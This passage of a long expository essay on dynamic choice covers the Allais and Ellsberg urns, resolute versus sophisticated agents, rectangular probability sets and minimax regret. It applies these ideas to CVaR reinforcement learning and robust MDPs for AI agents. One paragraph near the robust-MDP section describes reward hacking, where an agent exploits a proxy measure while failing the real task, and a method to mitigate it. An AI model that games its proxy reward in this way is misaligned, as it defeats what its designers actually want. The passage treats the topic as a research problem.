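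Raiffa turned this into a two-stage problem. Lotito sets it out in detail in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and a player will draw one at 9:00. If it is orange, she gets nothing. If it is white, she chooses at 9:05 between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8:55 she has to announce what she will choose if the ball is white.

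At 8:55 she is choosing between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. This is the second of Allais's two choice problems, and many people would announce that they will take the gamble. At 9:05, after drawing a white ball, she can have $1 million for certain, and many people would prefer that to the gamble.

This pattern can arise when the player values any prospect at four fifths of its expected utility plus one fifth of the utility of its worst outcome. Suppose her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.25 for $5 million. At 8:55 either plan could leave her with nothing, so planning to gamble is worth 0.8 × 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.100 and planning to take the million is worth 0.8 × 0.11 × 1 = 0.088. At 9:05 the sure million is worth 1, while the gamble, which could still leave her with nothing, is worth 0.8 × 10/11 × 1.25 = 0.909.

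### Three players at the urn

A naive player says she will gamble, but takes the million after drawing a white ball. Judged from 8:55, her strategy gave her an 11% chance of $1 million, which is the plan she had rejected. Someone who knows her preferences can also charge her for changing her mind. If she starts out committed to taking the million, she will pay a little before the draw to switch to the gamble. If the ball is white, she will pay again to switch back, and will have paid twice to return to the plan she started with. If the ball is orange, she wins nothing under either plan and has still made the first payment.

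A sophisticated player foresees that she would take the million, so at 8:55 she can't count on herself to gamble and expects only 0.088. Suppose someone offers to bind her to the gamble for a fee that lowers her utility by 0.01 whatever happens. Accepting gives her 0.100 − 0.01 = 0.090, which is more than 0.088, so she pays. But she could have gambled at 9:05 without paying, and she would then have been better off by the amount of the fee, whatever ball she drew and however the gamble turned out.

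A resolute player announces that she will gamble and then does so. She pays no fee and gets the prospect she liked best at 8:55. But at 9:05 she turns down a guaranteed million dollars, which she would prefer to the gamble if she considered only what lies ahead.

The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* defends preferences like hers and holds that both sophisticated and resolute players are safe from exploitation, because they never form a plan that they later abandon. This claim is too strong for the sophisticated player, because the plan she carries out includes paying a fee for something she could have had for free.

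### From consistent choice to independence

The axiom at stake is called independence. Write [A, p; Q, 1 − p] for a lottery that gives A with probability p and Q otherwise. Independence requires that

A ≻ B if and only if [A, p; Q, 1 − p] ≻ [B, p; Q, 1 − p]

for every Q and every p above zero, where ≻ means "is preferred to". Here A is the sure million, B is the gamble, Q is the prize for an orange ball and p is 0.11. The mixture property that Huntley and Troffaes use expresses much the same idea for choice functions.

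Raiffa defended the axiom by asking two questions about the urn. If the ball is white, should the player's choice depend on what she would have won with an orange one? And should the choice she announces at 8:55 differ from the one she makes at 9:05? Anyone who answers no to both questions has to announce the same choice whether an orange ball pays $1 million or nothing. The announcement is equivalent to Allais's first choice if an orange ball pays $1 million and to his second if it pays nothing, so the player can't give the popular answer in both cases.

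The economist Peter Hammond developed this into a general argument for expected utility. It has two main premises and some technical ones. The first is that an agent at any choice picks what it prefers among the prospects still open to it, and expects to do the same later. The second is that it should end up with the same prospects whether it chooses step by step or picks a whole plan at the start. In Hammond's words, "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" (from a passage that the philosopher Edward McClennen discusses in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990).

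At the urn, independence follows in three steps:

- The player prefers A to B, so by the first premise she takes A when the ball is white, whatever Q may be.
- Choosing step by step therefore gives her [A, p; Q, 1 − p].
- By the second premise she must also pick that lottery over [B, p; Q, 1 − p] when she compares whole plans, which is what independence requires.

Hammond calls the second premise consequentialism because it holds that only the available consequences should matter, not the order of the choices. Other writers use the same word for the first premise, that only what lies ahead matters. Neither premise has much to do with consequentialism in ethics.

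People who use decision trees in practice had a similar dispute. LaValle and Wapman argued in *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* (1986) that backward induction depends on independence. Hazen replied in *Does Rolling Back Decision Trees Really Require the Independence Axiom?* (1987) that most analyses of trees are proper without the axiom, and that the mistake is to convert the tree into a list of whole plans.

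Under backward induction, the player takes the million. That choice looks wrong only when she compares whole plans, and to compare them she has to multiply 0.11 by 10/11 and treat the result as an ordinary 10% chance. Someone on Hazen's side can deny that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to a single draw with the same overall odds. This defends backward induction, but it means that the way the organisers schedule a lottery can change its value to her, even when she has no decisions to make along the way.

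### Risks that did not come true

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina rejects the premise that only what lies ahead counts. He argues that for someone whose preferences do not follow expected utility, a risk she has run and survived is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still affects what she wants now. In his view, when the player holds the white ball, she should still include the 89% chance of an orange one. She then compares 0.100 with 0.088, just as she did at 8:55, and gambles. Lotito treats her as the same kind of agent as a resolute player because the two behave alike. However, a resolute player overrides her wish for the sure million, while Machina's player no longer has that wish once she has counted the risk behind her.

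The idea that a ball she didn't draw should matter is easier to accept in a case about fairness. A parent with one treat and two children tosses a coin to decide who gets it. After the toss, the parent has to give the treat to one child outright, which the toss was meant to avoid, but nobody thinks the parent should toss again. The losing child no longer has a chance, but having had one still makes a difference. A defender of expected utility can answer that the parent cares about fairness, so "won in a fair toss" belongs in the description of the outcome. But the player at the urn may care only about money, in which case there is nothing similar to add.

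McClennen also gives up independence, but he defends resolute choice, and so rejects the requirement that a player pick, at each choice, the prospect she then prefers among those still open. Resolute choice is attractive because the player does better by her original preferences than a sophisticated player can, without paying to commit herself in advance.

Seidenfeld's (1988) *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* started an exchange with McClennen and Hammond over whether to give up the independence axiom or the ordering axiom, which requires an agent to rank all its options. According to the *Editors' Note* to the exchange, Seidenfeld would give up ordering and keep independence, while Hammond would keep both. Seidenfeld argues that dropping independence leads to a kind of incoherence across successive choices, and that one way of dropping ordering avoids it.

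The player's numbers illustrate one form of such incoherence. At 9:05 she values the gamble at 0.909, the same as a sure prize with a utility of 0.909, so she would not mind if the organisers replaced the gamble with that prize. But at 8:55 the replacement lowers the value of the plan that ends in the gamble from 0.100 to 0.8 × 0.11 × 0.909 = 0.080. The plan of taking the million, worth 0.088, then moves from second place to first. This is a real problem for anyone who looks only ahead. Machina's player avoids it because she would not value the gamble and the prize equally at 9:05.

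### Paying a dollar for the same chances

So far the argument against the player has relied on her wanting the sure million at 9:05. Allais's two choices do not include that preference, so someone could give the popular pair of answers and still want to gamble at that point. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, extends Raiffa's tree so that the argument relies only on Allais's two answers.

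A coin toss decides which of Allais's two choices a person faces. If it lands heads, she can pay a dollar for the sure million or take the riskier gamble from the first choice for free. If it lands tails, she can pay a dollar for the riskier gamble from the second choice or take the safer one for free. A dollar is too little to change her mind, so she pays it either way. Before the toss, that gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus a dollar in every case. If she had refused to pay whichever way the coin landed, she would have had the same chances and kept the dollar.

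Gustafsson needs four premises to conclude that her preferences are irrational:

- A strict preference survives a small enough charge.
- At each point she can reach, a rational agent does not follow a plan when it prefers the prospect of another plan available there.
- A prospect is better than one with the same odds and worse prizes throughout.
- Preferences that force someone to break a rule of rationality in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

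The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Machina's player rejects that premise as stated, because after the coin lands she still takes into account the side that did not come up. She sees that paying on both sides would gain her nothing, so she refuses to pay on at least one of them.

*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* also criticizes Hammond's argument and replaces it with one based on sure losses, though it notes that some people deny that sure losses matter much. Sure losses seem a better basis than Hammond's second premise, that the shape of the tree must make no difference. That premise comes close to assuming what the player disputes, whereas she accepts that she would rather have a dollar than not.

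### Can a rational agent be resolute?

If resolute players escape the loss, the argument fails against them. In his later book, *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson therefore tries to show that being resolute either is irrational or doesn't avoid the loss. He starts from a principle called decision-tree separability, under which whether an option is rational should not depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach. He then goes through six accounts of what happens when someone keeps to a plan.

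On the simplest account, the player acts against her preference at 9:05. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational if her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. The player might answer that keeping the plan gives her more than she would have had without one. But at 9:05 the alternative to keeping it is a million dollars, not the inferior prospect she faced at 8:55.

Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she wants to gamble when the time comes. She then avoids exploitation by giving up the preferences she started with, which suggests that something was wrong with them. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it. Few people find that their decisions bind them like this, and if she did have such a power, it would be an extra option at 8:55, like Ulysses' ropes. The decision tree would then have to include it, and using it might have a downside.

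She might instead value steadfastness. This could be a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which of her preferences she acts on. Gustafsson replies that her overall preference already includes it. Or she might treat "gambling as planned" as a better outcome than just gambling. Gustafsson asks why she should care whether she planned it, since her reasons for making the plan no longer apply and having once made it is not a reason to gamble now.

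On the mildest account, she keeps to a plan only as long as she does not prefer to abandon it. Thornley recommends a similar policy to the trader, who had no preference between umbrellas and sunglasses in the afternoon. This policy can't help the player at the urn, who prefers the million and so would abandon her plan.

These objections are strong against someone who wants the million at 9:05 and gambles anyway, but weaker against Machina's player, who prefers the gamble at 9:05. To show that she is irrational, Gustafsson has to show that nobody can rationally care about a risk that is over. The argument for this rests mainly on the idea that past risks, like sunk costs, have no bearing on what to do now. People who accept that idea will find separability obvious, but people like Machina reject both.

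The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that the dispute depends on the player's goals. The player may care about the risks she faces for their own sake. If only the risks still ahead matter to her, taking the million serves her goals at 9:05, and it is no objection that it doesn't serve the goals she had at 8:55. If the whole day's risk matters to her, gambling serves her goals. Either way, she has no reason to satisfy both of Hammond's premises at once. Thoma adds that if attitudes to risk can be goals in themselves, even very weak principles fail, because someone might like certainty enough to choose a sure prize over a gamble that would pay more whatever happened.

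Alternatively, the player may care only about what she ends up with, and treat gambles as means to it. Then paying the fee is plainly a mistake, since it leaves her poorer in every case. But her wish for the million at 9:05 is now only an opinion about means, which she has no special reason to put ahead of her plan, so she can keep to the plan and avoid the loss. Thoma concludes that expected utility is one good way to avoid such losses, but not the only one. That seems the fairest reading of the arguments so far, which show that the player can't keep her preferences, look only ahead, and never pay for what she could have for free, but don't settle which of the three she should give up.

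### AI agents that limit tail risk

Designers of AI agents face the same problem when they want an agent to avoid rare disasters as well as do well on average. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it, and the total reward over one run is the return. A common measure of tail risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst runs. CVaR at the 10% level, for example, averages the worst 10% of returns. An agent that maximises CVaR optimises only its worst runs. Like the player's rule, CVaR gives extra weight to bad outcomes and violates independence.

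Suppose an AI agent directs a delivery van. On 90% of days the main road is open and the van earns 10. On the other 10% the road is closed, and the agent must choose between a long detour, which always earns 3, and a mountain pass, which earns 8 with probability 60% and 0 with probability 40%.

Over whole days, the worst 10% are exactly the days when the road is closed. A policy of taking the detour has a CVaR of 3, and a policy of taking the pass has a CVaR of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the agent should plan to take the pass. If it then finds the road closed and applies CVaR to what lies ahead, the worst 10% of trips over the pass all earn 0. The pass now scores 0 and the detour scores 3, so the agent takes the detour. As at the urn, it prefers the riskier option in advance but switches to the safer one on arrival. An agent that foresaw this would give up as much as 1.8 a day to have someone close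 the detour.

Judging each step separately can also make an agent take too much risk. Suppose the van breaks down on 5% of mornings, and the day earns 0. On other days the agent chooses between a route that always earns 3 and one that earns 8 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise. Once the van is running, the riskier route has a CVaR of (0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 8) / 0.10 = 4, so the agent prefers it to the sure 3. But over whole days, breakdowns make up half of the worst 10%, and failures on the riskier route make up almost all the rest, so the CVaR is 0.2 with the riskier route and 1.5 with the safe one.

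The usual remedy in reinforcement learning rests on another way of writing the measure. For a return R and a level α,

CVaR(R) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)] / α }

where E is the expected value. The best b marks the top of the bad tail. Once b is fixed, maximising the expression is the same as maximising the expected value of min(R, b), which is the return with everything above b cut off. That is ordinary expected utility, so backward induction works again. With b = 8, the pass is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 when the road is closed and the detour is worth 3, so the agent takes the pass, as planned. If it worked out a new b on finding the road closed, it would get 3. The pass would then be worth only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and it would take the detour.

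The agent therefore has to remember both b and the reward it has collected so far, since the cut-off applies to the total. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, solve the problem by adding this kind of information to what the agent tracks. The agent is then much like Machina's player, because its choice after a branch has been ruled out still depends on b, which was calculated taking that branch into account.

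Another approach adjusts the risk level during the run. For example, when the road is closed, the agent should look at the average of all its possible trips, not just the worst 10%, because all of them are already in the day's bad tail. Hau, Delage, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2023) show in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that a popular method of this kind can miss the best policy no matter how finely it divides the risk levels.

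More recent work mostly optimises risk over whole runs. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) observe that applying a fixed risk measure at each step often makes agents too cautious and leaves it unclear what the resulting policy optimises. The example of the van that breaks down shows that a per-step measure can also make agents not cautious enough. Moghimi and Ku's algorithm optimises a broader family of risk measures over the whole return, including weighted mixtures of CVaR at different levels.

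Methods that train directly on CVaR usually waste most of their data because they learn only from the worst runs. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen, Lacerda and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but caps its return, which gives the same optimum if the cap is right. The cap corresponds to b in the formula above.

An agent trained in this way is resolute, because training selects the policy as a whole and the agent follows it when the van reaches the closed road. Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preference has little force here, since the agent need not have a separate preference for the detour. That changes if the agent also plans while it is running. If it recalculates its CVaR from its current position, with a new b each time, it behaves like the naive player, and its worst days may be worse than those its designers measured in training.

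## The Ellsberg urn with a hint halfway

The player at Raiffa's urn knew the odds of every prize, but often an agent can say only that the true probabilities lie in some set. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A gambler can bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random, and every winning bet pays the same prize.

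One cautious rule is to find the lowest expected utility each bet could have, given everything the urn might contain, and choose the bet with the highest minimum. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this worst-case rule its standard form in 1989. If winning the prize has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, this means choosing the bet with the highest minimum chance of winning.

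In this version, someone draws the ball and tells the gambler whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins. If it isn't, she bets on red or black. The tree starts with a circle for the hint, and the "not yellow" branch leads to a square for her bet and then to a circle for the colour. Her two strategies are planning to bet on black, which amounts to a bet on "black or yellow", and planning to bet on red, which amounts to a bet on "red or yellow". Let n be the number of black balls, from 0 to 60.

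| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, black or yellow | 60/90 | 2/3 |
| In advance, red or yellow | (90 − n)/90 | 1/3, if n = 60 |
| After "not yellow", red | 30/(30 + n) | 1/3, if n = 60 |
| After "not yellow", black | n/(30 + n) | 0, if n = 0 |

She plans in advance to bet on black, because 2/3 is more than 1/3. Once she hears that the ball is not yellow, she prefers red, because 1/3 is more than 0.

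The reversal happens because uncertainty about black and yellow cancels out in a bet on both colours. If the urn has fewer black balls, it has more yellow ones, so the bet has a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the mixture. Once the hint rules out yellow, the bet wins only if the ball is black, and the chance of that depends on the unknown mixture. The hint also makes her less sure of the chance of red, which was exactly 1/3 before and could now be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

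A naive gambler switches to red and ends up with the bet she had rejected. A sophisticated gambler foresees the switch, so she values the tree at only a third of the prize. She would give up as much as a third of the prize to place her bet before the hint, even though the hint is free and accurate.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, compare this tree with another in which a yellow ball loses. In that tree, the gambler plans to bet on red because it has a 1/3 chance of winning, while black might have none. She still prefers red after the hint. The two trees are identical from "not yellow" onwards, so anyone who uses backward induction must bet on the same colour in both. But people typically choose red when yellow loses and black when yellow wins. This conflict has the same form as Allais's, with the yellow ball in place of the orange one.

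### Enlarging the set of probabilities

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, remove the reversal by changing the set of probabilities. They require it to be rectangular, which means that every belief in the set about the hint can combine with every belief in the set about what follows. Write N for "not yellow" and Y for "yellow". If m, p and p′ are any three members of the set, it must also contain

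m(N) p(· | N) + m(Y) p′(· | Y)

where the dot stands for any event. The gambler's original set fails this test, because a single number, n, fixes both the chance of the hint and the chances after it. The chance of "not yellow" is (30 + n)/90, which runs from 1/3 to 1. The chance of red after that hint is 30/(30 + n), which runs from 1 down to 1/3 as n rises.

The enlarged set lets these two chances vary separately. It can therefore combine the chance of "not yellow" from an urn with no yellow balls, which is 1, with the chance of red after that hint from an urn with no black balls, which is also 1. The ball is then sure to be red, so the lowest chance of "black or yellow" is now 0. "Red or yellow" loses only if the ball is black. The highest chance of black in the enlarged set is 1 × 2/3, so the lowest chance of "red or yellow" is still 1/3. The gambler now plans to bet on red and does so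 after the hint, but she has become consistent by giving up the preference she started with.

Epstein and Schneider prove that, under some background conditions, someone who applies the worst-case rule at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if her set of probabilities is rectangular and she updates each one by Bayes' rule. They present this as the counterpart of the familiar result for expected utility, where consistency requires updating a single probability by Bayes' rule.

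The obvious objection to the enlarged set is that it lets the chance of red run from 1/9 to 1, although the gambler knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider work through the urn with a narrower range, in which the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Enlarging that set reduces the lowest chance of "black or yellow" from 2/3 to 4/9 and leaves that of "red or yellow" at 1/2, so the ranking reverses there too. They concede this and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

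They also reply that the enlarged set represents the gambler's preferences after she has taken backward induction into account, not what she thinks the urn might contain, so she can still believe that a third of the balls are red. That answers the charge that she believes something absurd. It does less to explain why she should turn down a bet she knows wins two times in three for one that might win only one time in three.

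Their other reply is that in many problems nothing has to be given up. Suppose a price rises or falls by 1 each day, and an investor will say only that the chance of a rise is between 40% and 60%, whatever happened before. Such one-step beliefs generate a rectangular set from the start. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If the urn hint revealed whether the ball is red, the gambler's original set would already be rectangular, since the chance of red is fixed and the split between black and yellow is open. So two people who know the same things about the urn may need different sets because they expect different hints.

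In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) study a similar condition for regret with sets of probabilities and say that rectangularity often fails in practice. They also criticise updating each probability in the set separately. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 25% and 75%. Updating this way leaves the range at 25% to 75% even after 100 heads in a row, because each candidate figure gives the same forecast for the next flip whatever the earlier flips showed.

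Backward induction also restricts rules less extreme than the worst-case rule. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that in problems of consumption over time, an agent that evaluates plans recursively must have a constant aversion to unknown odds. This means its aversion does not change if every outcome improves by the same amount of utility.

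### Keeping the plan and changing the update

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the gambler's original preference and change how she learns. After the hint she keeps only some of her probabilities, and which ones depends on her plan and the options she had. In the tree where yellow wins, she can keep those for urns with at least 30 black balls. The lowest chance of winning is then 1/2 for black and 1/3 for red, so she bets on black as planned. In the tree where yellow loses, she can keep those for urns with at most 30 black balls, and she bets on red.

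To show how far this can go, they add a third option: after hearing "not yellow", she can also take a sure payment worth 0.6. Her plan in each tree stays the same, because planning to take the payment guarantees only 0.6 where yellow wins, against 2/3 for black, and only 0.2 where yellow loses, against 1/3 for red. But to carry out these plans, she must now think that black has at least a 60% chance in the tree where yellow wins and that red has at least a 60% chance in the tree where yellow loses, even though she has heard the same hint about the same urn in both.

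That is hard to accept as a description of what she believes. Hanany and Klibanoff place their rules in the tradition of Machina and McClennen, who hold that earlier choices can properly influence later ones. On that view, the retained probabilities help her carry out a plan that was good as a whole. Under both remedies, therefore, her set of probabilities no longer simply records what she knows about the urn. Hill (2020) argues that the dilemma arises because standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency badly, and that a better version removes the conflict.

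Which of these two remedies is better seems to depend on the source of the uncertainty. If each step depends on a separate unknown, a rectangular set describes the uncertainty correctly and backward induction has no drawback. If one unknown affects the whole problem, as n does here, enlarging the set discards knowledge the gambler has, so she has a good reason to choose her plan as a whole.

### Rules that can leave both bets open

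The worst-case rule gives every bet a single number, so it ranks them all. Two other rules for sets of probabilities leave some bets unranked. Under maximality, an agent rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility on every probability in the set. Under E-admissibility, an agent accepts any option that is best on at least one probability in the set. The walker used this rule when she put the chance of rain between 30% and 70%.

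In the urn problem, both rules allow either bet, before and after the hint, because black is better if the urn has more than 30 black balls and red is better if it has fewer. This avoids a reversal but doesn't help the gambler choose between the bets.

A sure payment of 0.4 after "not yellow" separates all three rules. Either red or black always has a chance of at least 1/2, so the payment is never the best option, and E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality accepts it, because neither red nor black beats 0.4 for every possible urn. The worst-case rule picks it outright, since 0.4 is more than the 1/3 that red guarantees. (If the gambler could toss a fair coin to choose between red and black, she would win half the time whatever the mixture, and all three rules would reject the payment.)

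Maximality and E-admissibility meet the conditions of Huntley and Troffaes's theorem, so backward induction works for both. The worst-case rule does not meet those conditions in general. At the urn, a gambler who works backwards deletes black at the last choice, so she never finds the plan her own rule prefers at the start. Huntley and Troffaes show that the worst-case rule is subtree perfect if every event has a lowest probability above zero and she can compute a plan's lowest value from the lowest values of its branches. A rectangular set makes that computation possible.

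### Planning against the worst model

AI agents face the same problem when they plan with a model of their surroundings that may be wrong. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent is in one of several states and picks an action. It then collects a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In a robust MDP the agent has a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities, and it looks for the policy π with the best worst-case return:

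max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

Researchers often imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks P. The set is s-rectangular if the adversary's choice at one state puts no limit on its choice at any other, and sa-rectangular if its choices for different actions are separate too. An sa-rectangular set allows backward induction with a worst case at every step:

v(s) = max over a of { min over P(s, a) of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ] }

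Here v(s) is the guaranteed value of being in state s, r is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent can start from any guess for v and apply the equation repeatedly, and each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ.

Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient general method. The best policy may have to remember the whole history, and there may be no policy that is best for every way of starting. Grand-Clément also proves a converse that resembles Epstein and Schneider's theorem. If the set is closed, bounded and convex, this kind of recursion gives the right value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular.

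One of Grand-Clément's examples shows the extra caution that results, and its numbers can be applied to a software agent that manages a market stall. A coin toss assigns the stall to the beach or the station. At the beach it sells ice cream, which earns 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. At the station it can stay closed and earn 0, or sell umbrellas, which earns 1 on a wet day and loses 1 on a dry one. The chance of rain, p, could be anything from 0 to 1, but it is the same in both places.

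If the agent plans to open at the station half the time, at random, its expected earnings are ½(1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = ¼, whatever p is. Umbrella sales offset the risk to ice cream sales, just as the bet on yellow offset the risk of the bet on black. But if the agent applies the worst-case rule once it is at the station, it stays closed, because selling umbrellas might lose 1. With a rectangular set, it plans to stay closed from the start, because the worst case can now combine rain at the beach with dry weather at the station. This makes the agent consistent but lowers its guaranteed expected earnings from ¼ to 0.

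Rectangularity can also remove the benefit of learning. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the chance p of moving to the first is unknown but the same from both. The agent in effect bets on which state it will move to next. A policy that ignores history can guarantee an average loss of at most 1/3 per period. A policy that observes one move and bets on the same state from then on can keep the average loss to 1/4 after that. With a rectangular set, each state has its own unknown chance, and the agent can do no better than 1/3 however much it observes.

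### Relaxing the assumption

Researchers have looked for sets that limit the adversary without losing the recursion. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that sa-rectangular sets can make policies overly conservative, and describes s-rectangularity and r-rectangularity as weaker alternatives. Under r-rectangularity, all the transition probabilities are known mixtures of a few unknown distributions, so an error in one of these distributions affects many states. Grand-Clément's results make this approach look less promising. If rewards do not depend on the next state, any history-independent policy has the same worst-case return under the original set as under the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it, so the agent has to be just as cautious. If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with a single unknown distribution.

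Another approach, called "lightning does not strike twice", lets the adversary depart from a standard model only a fixed number of times, k, in each run. Backward induction works again once the agent adds the number of departures so far to its description of the state. The van that limited its tail risk did something similar when it kept track of its cut-off and its earnings. But the agent must be able to tell when a departure has happened, and usually it sees only which state came next.

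Other work keeps the coupled set, which makes the problem harder or the answer approximate. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) encloses a coupled set in several rectangular ones, some tighter than others, so the resulting guarantees still hold for the original. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows non-rectangular sets, but this adds a term to its error analysis that reflects the distance to the nearest rectangular set. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies long-run average reward and assumes little about the set, so it can cover joint confidence regions, which statisticians get by estimating all the probabilities together from the same data.

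Coupling also matters when the uncertainty is about the reward. Designers often train an agent on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the agent may learn to score well on the proxy while doing badly at the real task, which is called reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has the agent plan against the worst true reward that still correlates with the proxy to a given degree. The correlation ties the states together, because a true reward that departs from the proxy in some states has to stay close to it in others. A rectangular set would remove that link and allow the proxy to be as wrong as possible in every state at once, so the agent would have little reason to follow it anywhere.

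## The student who plans to study tomorrow

Unlike the gambler at Ellsberg's urn, who changed her mind because of something she learned, an agent using minimax regret can change its mind without learning anything. The walker tried this rule when she had no probability for rain, and Halpern and Leung use it to explain procrastination.

A student has an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The exam will be either hard or easy, and she doesn't know which. Her payoffs combine how much she enjoys the two days with how well she does compared with her classmates. Halpern and Leung state their example in general terms, and these numbers meet their conditions:

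| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Play both days | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A plan's regret is how much less it earns than the best plan in the comparison set. If the exam is hard, the best plan earns 7, so playing and then studying has a regret of 7 − 3 = 4. That plan has the smallest maximum regret, so the student plays today and plans to study tomorrow.

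The next day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that plan from the comparison, the best payoff in a hard exam becomes 3, so studying has regrets of 0 and 2, and playing has regrets of 1 and 0. Playing has the lower maximum regret, so she plays again. If she keeps "study both days" in the comparison, the regrets stay as they were in the table. The maximum is then 4 for studying and 5 for playing, so she studies because of a plan she can no longer carry out.

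On the second day, studying beats playing by 1 if the exam is hard and loses by 2 if it is easy, whatever else she compares them with. The lost plan affects which of these differences decides the choice. If its 7 is included in the comparison, both options fall furthest short of the best result when the exam is hard, and studying falls less short there. If it is left out, studying falls short by 2 when the exam is easy and playing by only 1 when it is hard, so playing has the smaller maximum shortfall.

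Like the student, the trader who turned down the supplier's umbrellas had to remember an option she no longer had. But the trader's memory only settled a choice that her preferences left open, while the student's reverses a preference she would otherwise have.

### What a fixed comparison set can and cannot do

Halpern and Leung prove that minimising regret causes no reversals if the comparison set never changes and the agent learns nothing along the way. Each plan's regret stays the same throughout, so the plan with the smallest regret at the start still has the smallest among the plans that remain. The result also holds for agents who have a set of probabilities and minimise their largest expected regret.

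They also show that an agent who ignores plans that are no longer available cannot always avoid reversals. In two example problems, the agent can accept an offer, or refuse it and then choose between A and B. A pays 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, while B pays 2.1 and 1. In one problem the offer pays 3 and 0, and the best plan is to refuse it and take B. In the other the offer pays 0 and 3, and the best plan is to refuse it and take A. After refusing, the agent has the same options in both problems. If it ignores the lost offer, it must make the same choice in both, so it departs from its plan in one of them.

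Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, proves that if an agent looks only at the options still open to it, full dynamic consistency requires that its choices not depend on the menu at all, which rules out minimax regret. In one of Hayashi's examples, an investor can sell a stock now for a gain of 0, or hold it and sell after one or two price changes. He plans to hold it at first and sell if the price falls. The price then falls by 7. If he keeps holding, it will either rise by 11, leaving him 4 up, or fall by another 9, leaving him 16 down. If he compares only the options he still has, his largest regret is 9 from holding and 11 from selling, so he holds. If he also includes the option he had of selling at the start, his largest regret is 16 from holding and still 11 from selling, so he sells as planned.

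A fixed comparison set kept the investor to his plan even after he learned something, but that does not always happen. The gambler at Ellsberg's urn changes her plan when she hears that the ball is not yellow, even though she has lost no options. Suppose she has a regret of 1 if she loses and the other bet would have won. A plan to bet on black fails only if the ball is red, which has a probability of 1/3. A plan to bet on red fails if the ball is black, which could have a probability of up to 2/3, so she plans to bet on black. After the hint, the chance of red could be as high as 1, while the chance of black is at most 2/3, so she switches to red.

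Halpern and Leung instead recommend likelihood updating, in which the agent gives less weight to probabilities that made the news unlikely. The hint "not yellow" is only a third as likely if the urn has no black balls as it is if the urn has no yellow balls, so the urn with no black balls gets a third of the weight. With these weights, the largest expected regrets are 1/3 for black and 2/3 for red, the same as before the hint, so the gambler keeps to her plan.

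Likelihood updating can also cause a reversal. Suppose that before the hint she could instead have bought a ticket that pays two prizes, but only if the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, either of her bets would now pay one prize less than the ticket. The plan to bet on black and buying the ticket each have an expected regret of up to 1, while the plan to bet on red has exactly 2/3, so she plans to bet on red. Once she knows the ball is not yellow, the ticket no longer matters. The weighted regrets are again 1/3 for black and 2/3 for red, so she switches to black.

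So to avoid reversals in general, an agent that learns must keep lost plans in the comparison. It must also be able to work out its regret at the start from its regrets on the separate branches, and Halpern and Leung's version of rectangularity ensures that it can.

### Why should a lost option matter?

People who think only what lies ahead matters will object that the student is being irrational. On the second day she can get either 3 and 3 or 2 and 5, and she can't get the 7 either way. A classmate with the same two options who never had the chance to study on both days would play, so it seems odd that the student should study.

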